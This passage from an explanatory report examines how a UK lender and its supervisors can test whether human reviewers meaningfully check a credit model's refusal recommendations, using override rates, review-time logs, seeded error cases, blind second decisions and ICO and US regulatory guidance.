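A manager who learns that 10% of the recommendations are wrong might tell reviewers to override 10% of cases. They now need 70 more overrides a month. If they choose them at random from the 970 refusals they would have confirmed, about 6 will be right and 64 wrong. At £160 gained for each right override and £80 lost for each wrong one, the lender loses

64 × 80 − 6 × 160 = £4,160.

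Its override rate now exactly matches the model's error rate, which could look like excellent calibration in a report to the board.

A shrewder reviewer would approve 70 people with estimates around 10.5%. The lender expects to lose only £20 on each, and applicants don't complain about being approved. Managers could also meet the target without changing how reviewers work, by having the model recommend refusal whenever a document is missing, so that a reviewer "overrides" it when the document arrives.

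A maximum override rate would also cause harm, because a reviewer who had reached it would have to confirm the next refusal even if the payslip showed it was wrong. The override rate is more useful as a reason to investigate. If it falls from 3% to 0.5% in the month after the lender changes the screen, the model may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped checking, and someone should find out which.

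### Time, opened documents and written reasons

The lender's system can record when a reviewer opens a file and when they decide. If an experienced employee needs at least a minute to find a payslip and compare it with the recorded income, a reviewer who confirmed a refusal after eight seconds almost certainly rubber-stamped it. A long interval is much weaker evidence of a real review, because the reviewer may have left the file open during a phone call.

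An average review time can hide very short reviews. The example lender's reviewers average two minutes per case, but they could reach that average by spending 20 seconds on each of 900 files and 17 minutes on each of the other 100. Nine applicants in ten would then get practically no review. So the lender should report how many decisions took less than the shortest plausible time for a review, and whether those cases have anything in common, such as a high estimate.

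A log of opened documents is better evidence for the legal question. If a reviewer confirmed the refusal of our applicant without opening her payslips or any other document, they can hardly have taken the relevant data into account, as the ICO's draft criteria require. But opening a document doesn't prove that the reviewer read it, and reviewers who know that the lender counts clicks can open everything. The log also stops being useful if the lender improves the screen by showing the payslip next to the recorded income, because the reviewer no longer has to open anything.

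Written reasons can show what the reviewer noticed. "Income low relative to debts" could come from the model's explanation, while "payslip covers 15 to 31 May only" could come only from the document. But reviewers can paste stock sentences, and a language model can write a specific paragraph for every file in seconds, including details the reviewer never read. An auditor could check for stock sentences by taking a reason and trying to pick out the file it was written for from a set of five similar files. If the auditor does little better than the 20% expected from guessing, the reasons contain almost nothing specific to the individual applicants. This test would not detect a paragraph that software has tailored to the file.

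Firms should record why reviewers agree with the system as well as why they override it. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its toolkit for auditing AI, tells firms to log overrides with the reasons for them, and to log what reviewers considered in making their final decisions. If reviewers overrode the system in 30 of 1,000 cases, a lender that kept only the override log would have no record of their reasoning in the other 970.

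### Differences between reviewers and reversals on complaint

If a lender assigns cases to reviewers at random, the reviewers' override rates should be similar. Suppose two reviewers each handle 500 cases, and one overrides 25 while the other overrides 5. The gap of four percentage points is more than 3.5 times its standard error of about 1.1 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. An applicant's result evidently depends on who reviews the case. The figures don't show whether the first reviewer is better at finding errors or just more lenient.

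Similar overturn rates don't show that review is real either, because two reviewers who confirm every decision agree perfectly. Two reviewers who each overturned 3% of cases at random would still reach the same outcome about 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²), so a lender's claim of 94% agreement between its reviewers may reflect only chance.

Complaints give firmer evidence about individual cases. If a customer contests a refusal and the lender reverses it because the original data were wrong, the lender has found an error that a specific reviewer missed. But few people may complain. Suppose reviewers confirm 970 refusals a month, and 80 of them are wrong. If 5% of those 80 applicants ask for another look and 60% of their requests succeed, the lender reverses two or three refusals a month, or about 0.25% of the 970. It might present this as its error rate, although the true rate is 8.2%.

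A supervisor should worry if a firm reverses almost no decisions for the customers who do complain. The ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems*, guidance that predates the 2025 changes to UK law, tells firms to expect that many challenges to machine-learning systems could succeed, partly because a customer's circumstances may be unlike those in the training data. The ICO wants firms to record each request and whether it changed the decision, to amend the system if reversals are regular, and if necessary to suspend it if mistakes are grave or frequent.

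### What authorities ask firms to show

*Automated Decision Making*, a 2019 piece by ICO staff members Binns and Gallo, explained how firms could make solely automated decisions by mistake, using loan approval as one example. According to the legal blog Data Protection Report, its advice included regular monitoring reports that flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output. The ICO kept this advice in its later guidance, warning that these reviewers' decisions may effectively count as solely automated.

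Both parts of that test matter because frequent agreement alone can't settle the question. The example lender's reviewers agree with the model 97% of the time, but even perfect reviewers would agree 90% of the time. The ICO puts the burden on the firm to show that its reviewers judged the cases. If monitoring shows that a firm can't keep the risk within target levels, the ICO suggests temporarily increasing human scrutiny, or making sure the firm has a lawful basis and safeguards for decisions that have in effect become fully automated.

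The ICO's audit toolkit is more specific about testing. The ICO expects firms to document the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and errors they will tolerate, and to report the results to senior management. It also expects reviewers to have a manageable caseload. One option it suggests is "mystery shopping", in which a firm deliberately supplies misleading information to check that reviewers' input is meaningful. This resembles the use of seeded cases, but the toolkit describes it in a single sentence and doesn't specify a design.

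The ICO has little evidence on how well firms meet these expectations. Its *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), the draft impact assessment for its new guidance, concludes that oversight varies widely and cites a government survey of organisations that have adopted AI. In that survey, 84% reported checking automated outputs, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight. The organisations were describing their own practices, and the ICO notes that not all of their AI makes automated decisions. Our lender could honestly report significant checking, because its reviewers open a thousand files a month.

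The ICO reports that 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data, and 10% of large ones, said they used automated decision-making in 2024. Many organisations call their systems decision support instead. The ICO infers that true automated decision-making is rare because many systems keep some human involvement. That inference is weak because it assumes the involvement is meaningful, which the survey did not test.

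US bank regulators have become less specific about overrides. In their 2011 guidance on model risk, in the version published by the deposit insurer, the FDIC (2024), they told banks to evaluate the reasons for overrides and track how well the overrides performed. They said a high override rate is often a sign that the model needs revision, whereas the ICO worries about reviewers who never disagree. Both concerns are reasonable, and a bank could not address both by looking only at the override rate.

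The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* on 17 April 2026, replacing the 2011 text. It discusses monitoring whether a model still performs as expected, comparing its outputs with real outcomes, and "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by independent experts with enough standing to get changes made. It does not mention overrides. The experts examine the model as a whole, so a bank could follow all of the guidance without learning whether employees read the files. The guidance mainly concerns banks with over $30 billion in assets and excludes fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them.

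Banks also don't have to follow it. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism, although the Federal Reserve adds that the agencies may still act on violations of law or unsafe practices that stem from poor model risk management. In the same bulletin, the OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance for examining credit scoring models. Its November framework does cover whether approvals are real, but it applies more to generative and agentic AI than to an ordinary credit score. US banks therefore have little current federal guidance on how to test the people who review conventional credit decisions.

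### Seeded cases from closed files

A lender can measure the detection rate directly by adding seeded cases to the reviewers' ordinary queue. It could use altered copies of closed applications like those in the trial described earlier, where the model's data show half the applicant's income but the payslips are correct. Putting them in a live queue takes some extra precautions:

1. The lender replaces names, addresses and other identifying details.
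2. Two experienced employees check that a reviewer could find the error from the documents provided.
3. The system adds the case to the queue and intercepts the decision, so that no letter, payment or credit bureau search follows.

The test doesn't change who gets a loan, because the original applications closed long ago. As in the trial, the lender should also include applications that the model correctly recommends refusing.

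Suppose the lender seeds ten errors a month for four months, and reviewers catch 8 of the 40. The detection rate is 20%, and the Wilson formula from the previous section gives

(0.2480 ± 0.1329)/1.0960,

or a 95% interval of about 10% to 35%. That is too wide to tell whether reviewers catch one error in eight or one in four. It is still enough for a decision, because the whole interval lies well below the 61% at which fifteen-minute reviews would pay for themselves.

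| Errors caught out of 40 | Detection rate | 95% Wilson interval | Compared with 61% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20% | 10% to 35% | Clearly below |
| 18 | 45% | 31% to 60% | Just below |
| 24 | 60% | 45% to 74% | Inconclusive |
| 31 | 78% | 62% to 88% | Just above |

Forty cases are therefore enough to identify very bad or very good review, but any result from 19 to 30 means more testing is needed. The interval also assumes the 40 decisions are independent. If only two people reviewed them, and one caught all eight errors while the other caught none, the result mostly describes those two people and may change when one of them leaves.

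The lender can combine the detection rate with its real overrides to estimate how many errors reviewers miss. If a recheck confirms that 20 of the month's 30 overrides were right, and reviewers catch 20% of errors, the queue contained about 20/0.20 = 100 wrong recommendations, and reviewers missed about 80. The ends of the detection rate's interval give roughly 57 to 190 wrong recommendations. Even the low end implies about 37 missed errors, which the lender could not have estimated from the override rate alone.

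This calculation assumes the seeded errors are as hard to find as the real ones. Participants in the FCA's experiment found wrong data much more easily than ignored facts, so a lender that seeded only halved incomes could overestimate how well its reviewers find errors. It should also seed missing facts, such as a severance payment, base the mix on errors that complaints and audits have uncovered, and report results for each type separately.

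A supervisor could make the test harder to manipulate by preparing the cases itself and giving the same set to several lenders. This would also help small lenders, which may not have enough closed files or reviewers for a useful test. A lender that prepares its own cases has an incentive to make the errors easy to spot, so the people who prepare the cases should at least not report to the manager of the review team.

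### When reviewers recognise a test

Reviewers can sometimes recognise an altered file, for example because the payslip uses an old layout, the bureau record stops two years ago, or the applicant does not appear in the lender's telephone system. They will then check that file more carefully than usual. Suppose they recognise 10 of the 40 seeded errors and catch all of them, but catch only 6 of the other 30. Their score is 16 out of 40, or 40%, which is twice their normal detection rate of 20%.

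The lender can check whether reviewers recognize seeded test files by comparing how long they spend on seeded and ordinary files. It can also ask reviewers, after they decide each case, to mark it if they suspect it was a test. If reviewers mark half of the seeded cases but hardly any real ones, the lender should discard the result and build better test files. If they mark both at about the same rate, they are guessing.

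Reviewers should know that the lender runs such tests, but not which cases are tests. If this makes them more careful with every file, real applicants benefit and the measured rate is accurate for as long as the testing continues. A lender that tests for one month a year and announces the month would measure only how its reviewers behave in that month.

Lenders should interpret individual reviewers' scores cautiously. A lender learns very little about a reviewer who misses three of five seeded errors, and punishing that reviewer would encourage colleagues to warn each other about files they suspect contain seeded errors. Repeated poor results can still justify retraining the reviewer or checking their recent decisions.

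### Blind second decisions

Seeded cases contain errors that the lender invented. To find real errors, the lender can ask a second reviewer to decide a sample of already reviewed applications without seeing the score, the recommendation or the first reviewer's decision.

Suppose the lender draws 100 of the 970 confirmed refusals at random. It mixes them with 50 applications that the model approved, so that the second reviewers can't assume the model recommended refusal in every case. At fifteen minutes each, the 150 reviews cost £1,125. About eight of the 100 refusals are wrong. If the second reviewers find five of these, and also want to approve five people whom the lender rightly refused, they disagree with ten of the refusals. A third person has to resolve these disagreements by checking the documents and rerunning the model with any corrected data.

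The five confirmed errors suggest that at least 5% of the 970 refusals, or about 49, were wrong. Adding the 20 errors that reviewers corrected gives about 69 wrong recommendations and a detection rate of about 29%. The actual rate is 20%. The estimate is too high because the second reviewers also missed some errors, and people with the same training often miss the same ones. Chance could also move the estimate in either direction, since the interval for five errors in 100 runs from about 2% to 11%.

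A disagreement can't be counted as an error until someone resolves it, because two careful people may differ about an applicant with an estimate of 10.2%. Unlike seeding, this test can help the applicants in the sample. If the lender holds the decisions on their applications until the second reviewer has finished, the five people who were wrongly refused get their loans.

### Review with and without the recommendation

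The earlier trial used altered files to measure how much the recommendation influences reviewers. A lender can also measure this on real applications by hiding the recommendation in a randomly chosen half of the referred cases, again with some approved applications mixed in.

Suppose reviewers decide 1,000 referred cases, split at random into two groups of 500. They see the recommendation for the first group and approve 15 cases (3%). For the second group they see only the documents and approve 60 (12%). Random assignment makes the groups similar, so the nine-point gap (95% interval roughly 6 to 12 points) is good evidence that the recommendation itself changes decisions. In the first group, the recommendation turned about 45 approvals into refusals.

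This does not prove that the recommendation made the decisions worse. Suppose 30 of the 60 approvals made without it were right and 30 were wrong, while 10 of the 15 made with it were right and 5 were wrong. At the usual gain of £160 per right approval and loss of £80 per wrong one, the lender gains 30 × 160 − 30 × 80 = £2,400 from the first group and 10 × 160 − 5 × 80 = £1,200 from the second. Hiding the recommendation is then better for applicants who would otherwise be wrongly refused. It is also better for the lender if it adds less than about five minutes to each review, because at £30 an hour, longer reviews would use up the extra £1,200.

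In a real trial the lender would not know which approvals were right. It could put seeded cases, whose correct outcomes it already knows, into both groups, or ask a third person to examine the approvals and a sample of the refusals.

If reviewers approve 3% of cases whether or not they see a recommendation, they may be reaching the same conclusions independently or refusing nearly everyone out of habit. Cases seeded with errors can show which is happening, because habitual refusers will miss the errors either way.

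### A minimum record for one loan product

The ICO's draft guidance calls for a record of how a person took part in each decision, but does not specify what the record should contain. For each reviewed application, our lender could store the data and recommendation the model produced, which documents the reviewer had and which they opened, when the review started and finished, the reviewer's reason, any corrected data, and the final decision and when it took effect. The system can collect nearly all of this automatically.

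A supervisor would also need a summary for the whole product. The figures below are based on the running example, the invented test results above, and an added assumption that reviewers opened no document in 600 of the refusals they confirmed.

| Measure | Example result | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic approvals, automatic refusals and referrals | 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 | How many decisions had no reviewer |
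| Confirmed refusals with no document opened | 600 of 970 | How many referred cases lacked meaningful involvement |
| Overrides, and how many a recheck found right | 30, of which 20 right | How reviewers use their authority |
| Seeded errors caught, by type | 8 of 40 halved incomes | Whether reviewers find errors |
| Seeded correct refusals wrongly overturned | 0 of 40 | Whether reviewers overturn too much |
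| Errors confirmed by blind second decisions | 5 of 100 | Whether real errors remain after review |
| Errors in a random sample of automatic refusals | 15 of 300 | What the referral rule misses |
| Complaints and reversals, for reviewed and automatic refusals | Recorded separately | Whether customers find errors that the lender missed |

The lender should also report the size of each sample, who chose it and what result would count as failure. It should set the failure threshold before testing starts, because a manager who has already seen a detection rate of 20% may set the target at 15% so that the result passes. Apart from the totals, the 600 unopened files are probably the most important figure for customers, because the lender can identify those applicants and help them immediately.

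### Which result calls for which response

Whether a reviewer was meaningfully involved is a separate question from whether the review catches errors. Under the ICO's draft criteria, a competent reviewer who studies a file and misses the error has probably still been meaningfully involved, so a low detection rate does not automatically make every decision solely automated. It does mean that the lender can't honestly present the review as an effective safeguard.

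The lender should now treat the 600 refusals in which nobody opened a document as solely automated, unless the screen already displayed the relevant records. In the UK, that means giving those applicants the same information and right to human intervention that it owes the 3,000 people it refused automatically. It should not wait for the seeded results, because it already knows that nobody looked at the evidence.

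If reviewers catch 18 or fewer of the 40 seeded errors, the lender should repair the review before sending reviewers more work. It can do so by redesigning the queue along the lines of the Dutch guidance and testing again with new cases. On the earlier figures, raising the upper referral limit to 17% would cost £3,000 and send reviewers 40 more wrong refusals. Reviewers who catch 20% of errors would correct 8 of these, worth £1,280, while reviewers who catch 80% would correct 32, worth £5,120.

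*Widening referral* makes sense if review works but the random sample shows that most wrong refusals never reach it. With a detection rate of 80%, the lender would correct 80 of the 100 errors in its queue. That would leave 170 wrong refusals, 150 of them automatic, so further training for reviewers could help at most 20 people. The money would be better spent on the higher limit and on flags for problems, such as part-month payslips, that can affect applicants at any estimate.

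The lender should *declare the decisions automated* if a second test after the repair still gives a clearly inadequate result, or if it won't pay for the time proper review takes. It would then offer the safeguards to all 3,970 people it refuses. In the EU, it would first need to meet one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR. It could keep its reviewers, because their 20 correct overrides are worth more than the two-minute reviews cost, but it would have to stop citing them as proof that people make its lending decisions.
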